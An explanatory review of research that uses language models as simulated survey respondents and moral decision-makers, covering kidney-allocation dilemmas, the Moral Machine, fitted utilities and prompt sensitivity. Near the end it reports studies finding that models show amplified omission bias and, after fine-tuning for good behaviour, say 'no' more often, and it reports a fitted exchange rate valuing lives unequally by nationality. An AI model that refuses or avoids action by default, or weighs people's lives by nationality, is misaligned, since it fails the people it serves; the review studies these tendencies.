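# Simulating moral decisions and policy effects with LLM agents, and how far to trust the values they display

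## What is being simulated, and what it would mean to trust it

Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as stand-ins for human participants. They give a model a moral dilemma, an economic game or a survey question and treat its answers as data, either about the model or about the people it stands in for. Some researchers also simulate whole populations of people and expose them to a proposed policy to forecast its effects. The work draws on psychology, survey research and social simulation, and researchers disagree about how much it can show.

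Take a hospital with one kidney and two patients who could receive it. Patient A is 32 and has no dependents; patient B is 55 and supports two. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, put pairs of patients much like these to nine language models. A researcher could ask a model about the case in three ways:

1. Who should get the kidney? Or, with the model in the decision-maker's seat: which patient do you choose?
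2. Which patient would people choose?
3. If hospitals adopted a rule of favouring patients with dependents, what would follow?

What people would choose is a matter of fact that a survey can find out. The effects of a rule are also a matter of fact, but they show up only after someone has adopted that rule or a similar one elsewhere. The question of who should get the kidney may have no reference answer to check against. The same questions apply to a shelter budget. In *What Would an LLM Do?*, Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) had models choose among homelessness policies and then ran chosen policies through a simulation of Barcelona.

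*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) found that a model can give different answers about what is right, what people do and what it would do itself. The researchers used a dilemma about reporting a crime, varying the severity of the crime and the witness's relationship to the offender, from stranger to family member. They asked six models three questions about each version: is it right to report it, do people report it, and do you report it? On whether reporting is right, the median share of yes answers exceeded 0.9 for every model. The predictions about people were much lower and varied widely with closeness and severity. When a best friend had broken into a house, OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting was right but that people would not do it, out of loyalty. The models' own decisions were closer to their judgements of what is right than to their predictions. So anyone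 who took a model's decision as a forecast of human behaviour would expect far more people to turn in their friends than the same model predicts when asked directly.

A person can consistently think one should report a burglary by a friend, expect to report it themselves, and expect most others to cover for the friend. The researchers therefore seem too quick to treat this gap as an inconsistency that could lead to bad advice. The result does show that researchers have to state which question they asked.

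### How a language model produces an answer

Developers first train a model to predict what comes next in a large collection of documents. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that this takes more than knowing grammar. To continue a story about a man whose former colleague asks him for a reference for a job they both want, a model needs some representation of what the man wants. On their account, this "base model" can simulate many characters. Post-training then adjusts it on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", rewarding helpful and accurate replies. If they are right, the post-trained model answers a question that begins "would you" as that one character. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, are unsure how complete the account is.

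The answer comes out in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, z. The software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random:

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

T is the temperature, a setting the researcher controls. When T is near zero, the model almost always outputs the highest-scoring token. Higher values make the token probabilities more equal, so the same prompt can yield different answers on different runs. Researchers may then be tempted to treat sixty replies to one prompt as the answers of sixty people.

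Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested that assumption, mostly on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78% of calls. Told to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, it answered A in all 200 calls. The formula shows why raising the temperature does not help. On some tasks the favoured answer scored 14 units higher than the runner-up. At T = 1 the runner-up then appears about once in 1.2 million draws, and at T = 2, the highest setting OpenAI's interface allows, about once in 1,100. A 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17. Yet when asked for the distribution itself in a single call, the model gave 70 and 30. Those numbers were already in the prompt, but on 100 real survey questions, too, asking directly for the distribution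 came closer to the human results than collecting answers one at a time. Repeating a question mostly measures how consistent one model's output is, and gives little information about how much a population disagrees.

Post-training seems to be part of the cause, and it also affects how well models predict human behavior more broadly. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected records of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants and measured how much probability various models gave to each person's responses. Base models predicted people better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The differences are small, averaging 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models. But within one family, Alibaba's Qwen, the gap for instruction-trained models grew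 from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations. A likely reason is that developers reward correct answers, whereas people make mistakes. However, a model that researchers had trained further on human experimental data predicted people better than its base model, even on new tasks. Most simulation studies nonetheless use ordinary assistants because they are easy to get and to prompt.

### Personas and agents

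The usual way to make a model answer as someone other than the Assistant is to put a persona, a description of a person, in the prompt. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) use a story about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. In a survey from the 1980s, about 82% of people called this unfair or very unfair. Horton and colleagues gave GPT-4 the story with personas ranging from "You are a socialist" to "You are a libertarian", and with new prices from $16 to $100. Left-wing personas condemned the increase, right-wing personas were more accepting of it, and larger increases drew harsher ratings. In about half of the combinations of persona and price, all 100 answers were identical, though the answers of 100 real libertarians would surely vary.

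Even a very short persona can carry information about a group. In a test by C. Wang on a European social survey, cited in *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), adding a country label raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. But when Binz and colleagues added an individual participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, diagnoses and questionnaire results to the prompt, their models predicted that participant's behaviour hardly any better. A persona also has to overcome a strong default, the Assistant character. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) compared the internal activity of models playing many characters and found that the main dimension along which the characters differed ran roughly from the Assistant to everyone else.

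Unlike a persona, which only answers questions, an agent acts, observes the effect and adjusts, according to the definition in *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). The model cannot do this alone, so a surrounding program, the harness, describes the situation in a prompt, carries out the action the model returns, records what happened and prompts again. For simulation, an LLM agent is a model with a role, a situation and a choice of actions, often with a memory and other agents to respond to.

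The best-known example is the small town of 25 agents in *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023). Each agent had a running record of its experiences in plain English. The harness retrieved entries by how recent, important and relevant they were. It also prompted the model to plan each agent's day and, from time to time, to condense entries into general conclusions. The researchers gave one agent the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days the invitation spread, and several agents turned up at the right time. Park and colleagues add that verbs such as "go" and "decide" are shorthand and don't imply human-like agency, and the same applies to saying that a model "chooses" a patient.

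### From hand-written rules to simulated publics

Simulated societies are much older than language models. In the early 1970s, the economist Thomas Schelling placed two groups of agents on a grid and gave them a single rule, which was to move if too few of their neighbours belonged to their own group. Even mild preferences for neighbours of the same group produced sharply segregated neighbourhoods. This was an early agent-based model, a simulation in which many agents follow behavioural rules and the researcher observes the collective outcome. Such models are attractive because they can show how individual behaviour produces a social outcome that no agent's rule specifies.

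*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes how the method grew quickly in the 1990s, as computers became cheap, and stalled after 2010. Critics objected that real people do not follow a handful of if-then rules, and that modellers took the rules from their own intuition. A flexible model could fit almost any data, and several different rules could produce the same pattern. Schelling's model showed one way segregation could arise, but it could not establish that American cities had segregated that way, and it left out discrimination by lenders and institutions.

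Language models seemed to answer the complaint about crude rules. *Out of One, Many* (2022) introduced "silicon sampling", in which the researchers gave GPT-3 first-person backstories matching the demographics of American survey respondents and compared its answers with the real ones. Park and colleagues' town followed in 2023, and then many simulated economies, epidemics and social networks. The latest simulations forecast the effects of policies. In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) used ten personas to predict how residents of the United Arab Emirates would change their movements under Covid-19 rules. The simulation's average error was 20.7% lower than a statistical baseline's. But it did worse than the baseline in three of six categories, and the overall gain comes entirely from trips to workplaces. Averaged over the other five categories, its error was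 29.4 percentage points, compared with 24.9 for the baseline.

The complaint about evidence persists, and Larooij and Törnberg think language models make it worse. Anyone can read a hand-written rule, however crude, to see why an agent stayed at home, which nobody can do with a model's billions of parameters. Larooij and Törnberg also found that many studies checked their simulations only by asking whether the behaviour looked believable. A modeller can use rules for some behaviour and a language model for the rest. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) treats that division as a central design choice, partly because LLM agents tend to drift towards an "average persona".

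### Why people want simulations, and why others doubt them

The most obvious reason is cost. Horton and colleagues ran their experiments in minutes for a trivial sum, which lets a researcher try dozens of wordings before paying any participants. Some policies are also too expensive or too risky to test on a real economy, and nobody should repeat some experiments on people. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2022) simulated Stanley Milgram's study, in which participants believed they were giving a stranger painful electric shocks, and reproduced its main finding. Companies see a market as well. Investors valued one firm in this business at $2 billion, according to *Simile raises $200M to survey AI 'twins' of real consumers* (Dina, 2026).

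There is good evidence in favor of simulation. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, cite a test on 70 preregistered American experiments in which GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in treatment effects, after a correction for measurement error. They recommend using simulations now, but for pilots and exploration, where a false lead does little harm. Horton and colleagues, who have a financial interest in a simulation software company, also say that results need to be confirmed with real people.

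A language model learns from what people write, which differs from what they do, and its training data include much of published social science. When a simulation matches Milgram's result, the model may be predicting human behaviour or reproducing a famous study from its training data, and the output looks the same either way. Testing on new experiments avoids this problem, but only if someone then runs those experiments with people. Simulation is most attractive where there are no human data to check it against. A good record on American survey experiments gives some reason to believe a forecast about, say, a new rule for organ donation, but how much depends on how similar the two cases are, and there is no settled way to measure that.

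### Four senses of trust

A displayed value is a priority, such as youth over dependents, that an observer infers from a model's answers or actions without assuming anything about what produces it. Trusting a displayed value or a forecast can mean at least four things.

Trusting a simulation can mean trusting that its answers are stable. If a model picks patient A, it should still do so when the patients appear in the other order or the question is in French. Horton and colleagues translated the shovel story into ten languages and replaced the shovels with other goods, such as bread before a holiday, and the pattern held. If the answers aren't stable, the study has only measured the effect of its own wording. Stability alone proves little, though, since a model that answered "report it" to every dilemma would also be stable.

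Trusting a model's answer to a moral question can mean believing that the answer predicts the model's own conduct. A model asked whether it would report fraud only produces text. Researchers have to observe separately what an LLM agent does when it has evidence of fraud and a working email account. The difference matters most to people who want to deploy the model, and hardly at all to a pollster.

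For a pollster, a trustworthy simulation is one whose answers match real people's in spread as well as average. In the kidney study, 17% of human choices went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to about 6% of the models' choices. Newer systems have not closed such gaps. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tried two ways of generating respondents with GPT 5.4, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found that digital twins, which are personas built from detailed data about real individuals, estimated public opinion poorly. The errors were especially large for Republicans and Black adults.

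Finally, a forecast can be right about what happens. In 14 US Senate races in 2026, synthetic polls missed the margin between the two parties by 8.3 points, while ordinary polling averages missed it by 6.4, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* Verasight sells surveys of humans, so it has a stake in the result, but anyone can look up the election returns. The effects of policies are harder to forecast than elections because people react to one another. Schelling's agents had only a mild preference for neighbours like themselves, yet they ended up in segregated neighbourhoods. A simulation could therefore get every individual's preferences right and still get the outcome wrong if it misrepresents how people interact.

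Whether the values are good is a separate question that no measurement can settle. A survey, or a perfect simulation of one, could establish that most people would give the kidney to the younger patient, but not whether age should count. Accuracy can even make a model a worse source of advice. Anthis and colleagues note that a faithful simulation of English people's opinions of the French has to include the opinions that are wrong. Including such prejudices makes the simulation more accurate, but it would make the model a poor judge of who deserves a transplant.

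## Setting the dilemma and inferring values from choices

Researchers infer the values a model displays by giving it dilemmas, recording its choices, and working out which priorities would explain them. The design of the dilemmas determines much of the result.

### Which question to ask

*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* shows how to isolate the effect of the question itself. Its crime-reporting dilemma has four levels of severity and four of closeness. For each combination, the researchers wrote 27 versions, using three types of crime, three descriptions of each crime and three phrasings of the relationship. For each version, they asked what is right, what people do and what the model would do. This produced 1,296 prompts (27 × 4 × 4 × 3), and six models answered each one three times.

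The three versions of a case differ only in the question, so the question must cause the gap between the models' predictions about people and their other answers. On average, the models predicted that people would report the crime only about half the time.

It is much less clear whether the predictions about people are correct. The researchers compared them with the judgements of four annotators on 80 cases and found a rank correlation above 0.90, with an average error of about 23 percentage points. But the annotators judged whether the witness *should* report the crime, which is the question about rightness. The comparison therefore mixes up two of the questions the study was designed to separate, and it can't show how often people would turn in a friend.

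### Where the dilemmas come from

The oldest source of dilemmas is philosophy. In the trolley problem, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Such cases are short and easy to vary, but the training data contain many discussions of them, so a model may only be repeating the usual answer. Posts by real people are messier and closer to what users ask about. Several studies take them from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum whose members vote on who was in the wrong. Those threads may also be in the training data, and the forum's members are not a representative sample of the public. Researchers can also have a model write the cases, as the relational study did with GPT-4 before checking the results by hand. This lets them control details such as severity, but the model may write cases that are easy for models to classify.

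*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) reviewed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Of these papers, 54% used artificial dilemmas, 35% used staged everyday situations and 20% used cases from real life; some used more than one kind. Nearly all used a fixed set of cases, ranging from 8 medical vignettes to more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem.

Snoswell and colleagues worry more that, in almost all the papers, the researcher has already picked out the morally relevant facts. By their count, only one paper made models find those facts in a raw stream of information. In the kidney cases, which are typical, the prompt lists each patient's age, dependents and drinks per day, so the model is shown what to weigh. A doctor reading a long patient file has to notice that there are children at home. Good performance on cases like these is therefore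 weak evidence that an LLM agent would notice a moral problem while doing other work.

### Forced choices and repetitions

Most studies force a choice between A and B. This makes the answers easy to count, but respondents who can't decide still have to pick one. Researchers can add an option such as flipping a coin, although people may choose it for different reasons. Hadi Hosseini, who led the kidney study by Dickerson and colleagues, suggests that people may flip the coin because they don't want to be responsible for the outcome. Someone could do that and still have a clear view of which patient is more deserving.

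Because a model's answers are partly random, researchers also repeat each question. If a model picks A with probability p, and n answers are independent, the standard error of the observed share (roughly, how far it typically lands from p) is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model is evenly split on a dilemma, the estimate of how often it picks A has a standard error of 16 percentage points after ten answers and 6 after sixty. If the model picks A 98% of the time, the standard error is only 4 points after ten answers. Most models give the same answer almost every time on most dilemmas, so a researcher usually learns more from writing new cases than from repeating old ones. At temperature zero, running an identical prompt twenty times gives hardly more information than running it once.

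### The average effect of an attribute

The simplest way to get from choices to a value is to subtract one share from another:

effect of an attribute = share spared with the attribute − share spared without it

If a model spares young characters in 70% of the scenarios where they are at risk and elderly characters in 30%, the effect of youth is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. Statisticians call this the average marginal component effect. An effect of zero means the attribute made no difference on average, and a negative effect means the model spared characters with that attribute less often.

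The best-known human data come from the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars that can't avoid killing someone. According to *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024), each visitor sees 13 randomly generated scenarios and chooses between two outcomes in each. The scenarios vary nine factors, including age, gender, social status, fitness, species, the number of characters and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. In 2018, Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions. Because the scenarios are random, young and old characters appear, on average, with the same mix of everything else, so a difference between their survival rates has to come from their age.

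Kazuhiro Takemoto put scenarios of this kind to four language models in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023). Like people, the models mostly favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, but their preferences tended to be more extreme. A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), extended the comparison to more than 50 models. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* tested whether a model shares the preferences of people who speak the language of the prompt. The models' preferences changed with the language but still differed from people's.

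The later work also tries to put a single number on how human a model's choices are. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) used 10,000 scenarios for standard models and 5,000 for slower reasoning models. The researchers computed the nine effects for each model and then its distance from the human results:

D = √(Σ (model's effect − human effect)²)

This number is convenient, but it doesn't show how the differences are spread across the factors. A model that differs from people by 0.1 on each of the nine factors has a distance of √(9 × 0.01) = 0.3. So does a model that matches people exactly on eight factors and differs by 0.3 on the ninth, which might be the preference for sparing the rich over the poor.

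A small distance between a model's choices and those of the website's visitors is not obviously good. The visitors tended to spare people of higher social status, so a model that ignored status would score as less human. The visitors were also volunteers, and the average of their answers across countries may not describe any actual person.

### How models weigh kidney patients

The kidney study, presented at the FAccT conference in June 2026, shows more about how models combine attributes. Dickerson and colleagues took their cases from earlier experiments, so they already had human answers to compare with. In the first set of 14 cases, models nearly always agreed with the majority of people when patients differed only in age or only in drinking. But when one 32-year-old had one dependent and the other had two, GPT-4o picked the patient with two in all 60 runs, as most people did, while Claude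 3.5 Haiku picked the patient with one 92% of the time.

The second experiment used eight types of patient. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. There are 28 possible pairs, and 289 people and 30 runs of each model judged all of them. For each type of patient, Dickerson and colleagues report a win rate, the share of its comparisons that it won. Averaging those win rates gives the effect of each attribute, in percentage points:

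| Attribute | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 years old rather than 70 | 30.5 | 53.0 |
| One drink a month rather than five a day | 45.0 | 29.5 |
| No other major illness rather than cancer in remission | 26.0 | 17.5 |

The largest possible effect in this design is 57 points, because young patients also compete with one another. DeepSeek-R1's age effect is close to that maximum because it picked the younger patient almost regardless of anything else. Philosophers call this kind of ranking lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked factor matters only when patients tie on the higher-ranked ones. People also tended to rank age above drinking, but they sometimes passed over a young patient who drank heavily and had cancer. Several models, including GPT-4o, put drinking first.

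Researchers can't tell a strict rule from a strong tendency by the average effect alone. An average effect of 30 points could come from a slight lean in every comparison or from a rigid rule that applies in only some of them, so researchers also need to look at the individual comparisons.

GPT-4o's priorities also depended on whether it had access to its earlier answers. In the main experiment, each model had this access, much as a human participant remembers their own answers. When Dickerson and colleagues removed that history, GPT-4o ranked age above drinking, so it is hard to say which ranking is GPT-4o's own.

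The study's temperature check also looks unreliable. In a case where the patients differed only in drinking, five models picked the lighter drinker in every run at temperature 1 and the heavier drinker in every run at temperatures 0 and 2. Temperature alone can't reverse a one-word answer like this, because dividing all the scores by the same number leaves their order unchanged. Something else probably differed between the runs, such as which patient was listed first.

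### Disagreement and indecision

Models agree with people most when people agree with one another. In a third set of cases, one patient was sometimes better on every attribute, and over 90% of people typically picked that patient, as did the models. In cases that earlier researchers had chosen for dividing people, most models often went against the human majority. The models gave more weight to the expected years of life gained and the number of serious crimes a patient had committed, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and obesity. MoralChoice (2023), a survey of an earlier generation of models, had already separated clear-cut from ambiguous cases for this reason. Agreement on clear-cut cases shows that a model can reproduce the common view, but it is weak evidence of how the model will resolve a real conflict.

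Dickerson and colleagues then let respondents flip a coin. People used the option across nearly all the cases. Most models hardly ever did, and even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which used it most, did so much less often than people. Indecision remained rare among the models when the researchers replaced the coin with statements that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that more information is needed. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

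Training can make a model flip a coin more often instead of choosing, but mostly not in the cases where people do. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on the decisions of 132 people, using 30 decisions from each person for training and 10 for testing. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from predicting 58% of the test decisions to 77%, and from 45% to 66% when the coin was an option. Yet more than 60% of the trained models' coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice, and the models missed more than 75% of the cases where the person had flipped the coin. A simple decision tree trained on the same data, with no knowledge of language or ethics, predicted 78% of the decisions, and 64% when the coin was an option. In these cases, the language model's much broader knowledge added almost nothing to predicting human choices.

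### From pairwise choices to utilities

Attribute effects work when a researcher can describe every option with the same few attributes. To compare a kidney transplant with a carbon tax, researchers usually fit utilities instead. A utility is a number for how strongly a chooser favours an outcome, and in the most common model the chance of picking A over B depends only on the difference between two such numbers:

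P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u_A − u_B)))

The model picks A 50% of the time when both options have equal utility, 75% when A's utility is 1.1 higher, and 90% when it is 2.2 higher. Fitting finds the utilities that make the observed choices most likely. Since only differences matter, the researcher can set one utility to zero and measure the others relative to it.

The formula makes predictions that can fail. Suppose a language model picks A over B 75% of the time and B over C 75% of the time. Each rate implies a utility difference of about 1.1, so A and C should differ by 2.2, and the model should pick A over C about 90% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, no set of utilities can reproduce all three results. The fit assumes that each outcome has a single utility, regardless of the alternative, the option's position and the rest of the prompt. It also treats every inconsistency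 as random noise.

Differences in utility are also hard to estimate when a model hardly ever varies its answers. In 13 of the 14 kidney cases in the first experiment, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 60 runs. When a model always picks A over B, the best-fitting difference between their utilities is infinitely large. Comparisons with other outcomes may limit it to a finite value, but otherwise any finite number comes from the settings of the fitting software. The utilities may then rank the outcomes reliably without showing how far apart they are.

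Utilities can fit an agent's choices perfectly even if the agent has no values. A program that always picked whichever option came first in the alphabet would never contradict itself, so utilities would describe its choices perfectly. A good fit shows that the choices follow a consistent order, but not what produces that order or whether it would appear in a different kind of task.

### Utility engineering

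The most ambitious attempt to infer values from pairwise choices is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers wrote 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so an algorithm selected the most informative ones. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options. A model that always picks "A", regardless of which outcome it labels, therefore scores 50/50, which the researchers interpret as indifference.

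Mazeika and colleagues fitted a close relative of the formula above, in which each utility is a bell curve instead of a single number. The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately. The largest models had circular preferences (A over B, B over C and C over A) in fewer than 1% of triples. The researchers could partly recover the utilities from the models' internal activity. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. They concluded that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense".

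The result that attracted most attention was an exchange rate between lives. For each country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for the utility of saving N people,

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

and then looked for the numbers at which two countries' curves have equal utility. They report that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

An exchange rate of ten can come from a modest preference if the model's choices depend little on how many people are saved. If both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is exp((b₁ − b₂) / a), so a rate of ten requires a gap of 2.3a between the two values of b. With a slope of only 0.2, which means low sensitivity to numbers, the gap is 0.46. In the logistic formula, that corresponds to picking the Japanese option 61% of the time when the numbers are equal. GPT-4o's slope may be steeper than this, but we can't tell from the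 ratio alone.

The prompt describes two observations about the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. It doesn't put the model in charge of anything or state that the people in the other option will die, so a person might reasonably take it as a question about which piece of news is better. To learn whether a model would sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, researchers would need to give it a decision in which saving the one means the ten die.

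In the same study, Mazeika and colleagues told a Llama model to answer as various American politicians and fitted utilities to each of them. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at 0.13. So one model can produce several orderly but very different sets of preferences, depending on who it is told to be. The utilities from an ordinary prompt may likewise belong to the Assistant character that post-training produced. They could still matter a great deal, since that is the character most users meet, but a researcher can't assume that they hold when the model plays other roles.

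### Replies to the claim of coherent values

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that a fit to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three weaker and three stronger versions of each, making a ladder of seven steps. After people and another model checked the ladders, 100 remained. They compared every step with 30 unrelated outcomes, 20 times each, and counted how often the share of wins rose or stayed the same at every step up the ladder.

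Across 16 model configurations, only 59.5% of the ladders passed. When asked to compare two steps of the same ladder directly, the models picked the better one 97% of the time. They could evidently tell which step was better, but their comparisons of those steps with something else didn't reliably reflect this. Larger models were not consistently more coherent. Letting a model reason before answering helped more, raising the pass rate from 25% to 58% for the smallest version of GPT-5.4 and from 41% to 59% for the full version. Ladders about religion and personal freedom did worst, perhaps because the training data contains so much disagreement about those subjects.

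This is good evidence against a single tidy value system, but the pass rate makes the models look more erratic than they are because one small dip fails a whole ladder. If each of the six upward steps had an independent 92% chance of going the right way, about 60% of ladders would pass. Flat ladders also pass, so a model can pass by picking the same side at every step, without responding to the improvements. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80% with reasoning on, but its results were unusually flat. A separate test found a reliable upward trend in only 58% of that model's comparisons, compared with an average of 77% across all the configurations. The models' choices generally move in the right direction, but their fine ordering is unreliable.

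Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, found a similar problem with amounts of money. They asked models to judge what a described person would pay for various things. If someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should pay $10 to swap the second for the first. The models' judgements were not consistent in this way, and Ford and colleagues conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise them. Because the models were judging another person's preferences, the result bears more directly on tools that act for a user than on the models' own values. But it shows that a model can give numbers that look sensible individually but are inconsistent with one another.

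Consistent preferences might also fail to affect anything else the model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, offered models outcomes in return for high-quality work. For every task and model tested, offering outcomes the model had strongly preferred in pairwise choices led to no better work than offering outcomes it had rejected or offering nothing. Post-training may already push models to do their best on every task, leaving no extra effort for an incentive to elicit. Models might also treat the promised reward as fiction. Even so, the claim that fitted utilities are goals requires evidence that they influence behaviour outside the questionnaire, and this experiment found none.

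Mazeika and colleagues have shown that larger models answer one type of question in an orderly way. The answers are more orderly than random text generation would produce, and they can reveal biases that contradict what a model outputs when asked about them directly. The fit doesn't establish the stronger claim that a model has one set of values which guides it across situations, and that claim has done badly in later tests.

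### Scoring the verdict or the reasoning

All of these methods, like most others, use only the verdict, which is the option that the model picks. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, all but one evaluated verdicts, and 75% compared them with a reference answer, such as a majority vote. Only 48% asked the model for a justification, and 15% assessed whether a verdict was reasonable even if it differed from the reference.

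Snoswell and colleagues want researchers to score a model's reasoning rather than its verdict. Reasonable people disagree about many dilemmas, so it makes little sense to mark a model wrong for departing from the majority. A model can also reach an acceptable verdict for a bad reason and then go wrong when the case changes. For example, one person might pick the 32-year-old because younger patients will benefit for longer, and another might pick the same patient only because that patient comes first. Their choices would differ if the order were reversed.

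Judging a model's reasoning also requires a standard, and reasoning is harder to score than a choice between A and B. The relational study searched the models' explanations for words from a dictionary of moral terms and counted them. Words about loyalty were more common when models predicted what people do, which fits their prediction that people protect their friends. But the method also counted "theft" as a fairness word, so an explanation could score higher on fairness just by naming the crime.

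A more serious attempt is MoReBench (2025), in which philosophers wrote lists of 10 to 30 criteria for what a good analysis of each dilemma should include. Even leading models met only about 60 to 75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, argue that these scores understate what the models can do. The philosophers had to list everything relevant, while the models had to write an answer, and a good answer leaves things out. When Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to list criteria too, the models' lists covered 84 to 89% of what the philosophers had included. They also found that 44% of the human lists broke the benchmark's own rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting those lists raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average.

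Zhu and Lazar argue convincingly that the original scores were too low, but less convincingly that models reason well. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points in its lists, only a few percentage points less than the leading models. Either small models are already excellent at listing considerations or the task is fairly easy. Weighing considerations against one another is harder, and the kidney study found models relying on a single attribute when they had to do this. Seth Lazar co-wrote both *Beyond Verdicts* and this reply, so the disagreement is more about whether anyone can yet measure reasoning than about whether it matters.

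A pollster who wants to predict how people would vote on a transplant rule needs only the model's verdicts. Someone choosing a model to advise a transplant committee also needs to know its reasons, and shouldn't rely on its explanation alone, since a model can write a persuasive justification for a choice that something else produced. A better approach is to change the fact the model cites and see whether the verdict changes. If a model says it chose a patient because she has two children, it should be less likely to choose her when she has none.

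## Checking whether the choices survive a change of wording

A choice that reflects a value should also stay the same when only the wording changes. Prompt sensitivity means that a model's answers change with wording, order or format that should not matter. A researcher can easily test for it by swapping the order of the options, reversing a yes/no question, paraphrasing the case, translating it, asking for a rating instead of a letter, or adding an irrelevant sentence. The researcher also needs to repeat the original prompt at a temperature above zero, for comparison.

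### Reversing the question

Suppose a nurse could break a hospital rule to help a patient. A model answers yes 30% of the time when asked "Should she act?" and 40% of the time when asked "Should she refrain?" The second result implies that it favours acting 60% of the time. A study that used only the first question would report that the model opposes acting, while one that used only the second would report the opposite. The 30-point gap comes from the wording, so neither figure alone is the model's view.

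Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, splits such a pair of results into two numbers. Let p₁ be the share of answers in favour of acting when "yes" means acting, and p₂ the share when "no" means acting. Then

stance = p₁ + p₂ − 1

pull towards "yes" = p₁ − p₂

Both run from −1 to +1. For the nurse, the stance is 0.30 + 0.60 − 1 = −0.10, which corresponds to acting 45% of the time. The pull is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30, which is towards "no". The model leans slightly against acting, but the wording matters three times as much. This calculation assumes that the wording pushes equally hard in both directions, which is less safe when one of the shares is close to 0 or 100% and has little room to move.

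The gap could also be due to chance. With ten answers to each question, its standard error is about 21 percentage points, so a gap of 30 points is weak evidence of a real difference. A hundred answers to each would reduce the standard error to under 7 points.

Reversing the question also separates a tendency to answer "no" from a preference for inaction. If every question has the form "Should she act?", both lead to the same answer. When the question is reversed, a model that tends to answer "no" will choose action, while a model that prefers inaction will switch to "yes".

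### Inaction and the word "no"

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports both tendencies in chatbots. In their first study, the researchers gave 22 dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and to a representative US sample of 285 people. Thirteen were moral dilemmas that set costs and benefits against a moral rule, for example whether to allow medically assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the common good, for example whether to save water in a drought. In those nine, the models were more altruistic than people. In the moral dilemmas, they had a stronger preference for inaction (omission bias) than people did. This held whether or not acting meant breaking a moral rule, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

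404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports how often models and people chose to help others. The models chose to help about half the time when helping required doing something new, but 99.25% of the time when it only required carrying on, such as staying in a hated job that helps a lot of people. People chose to help about half the time in both cases. A researcher who asked only the second type of question would have concluded that the models were almost perfectly altruistic.

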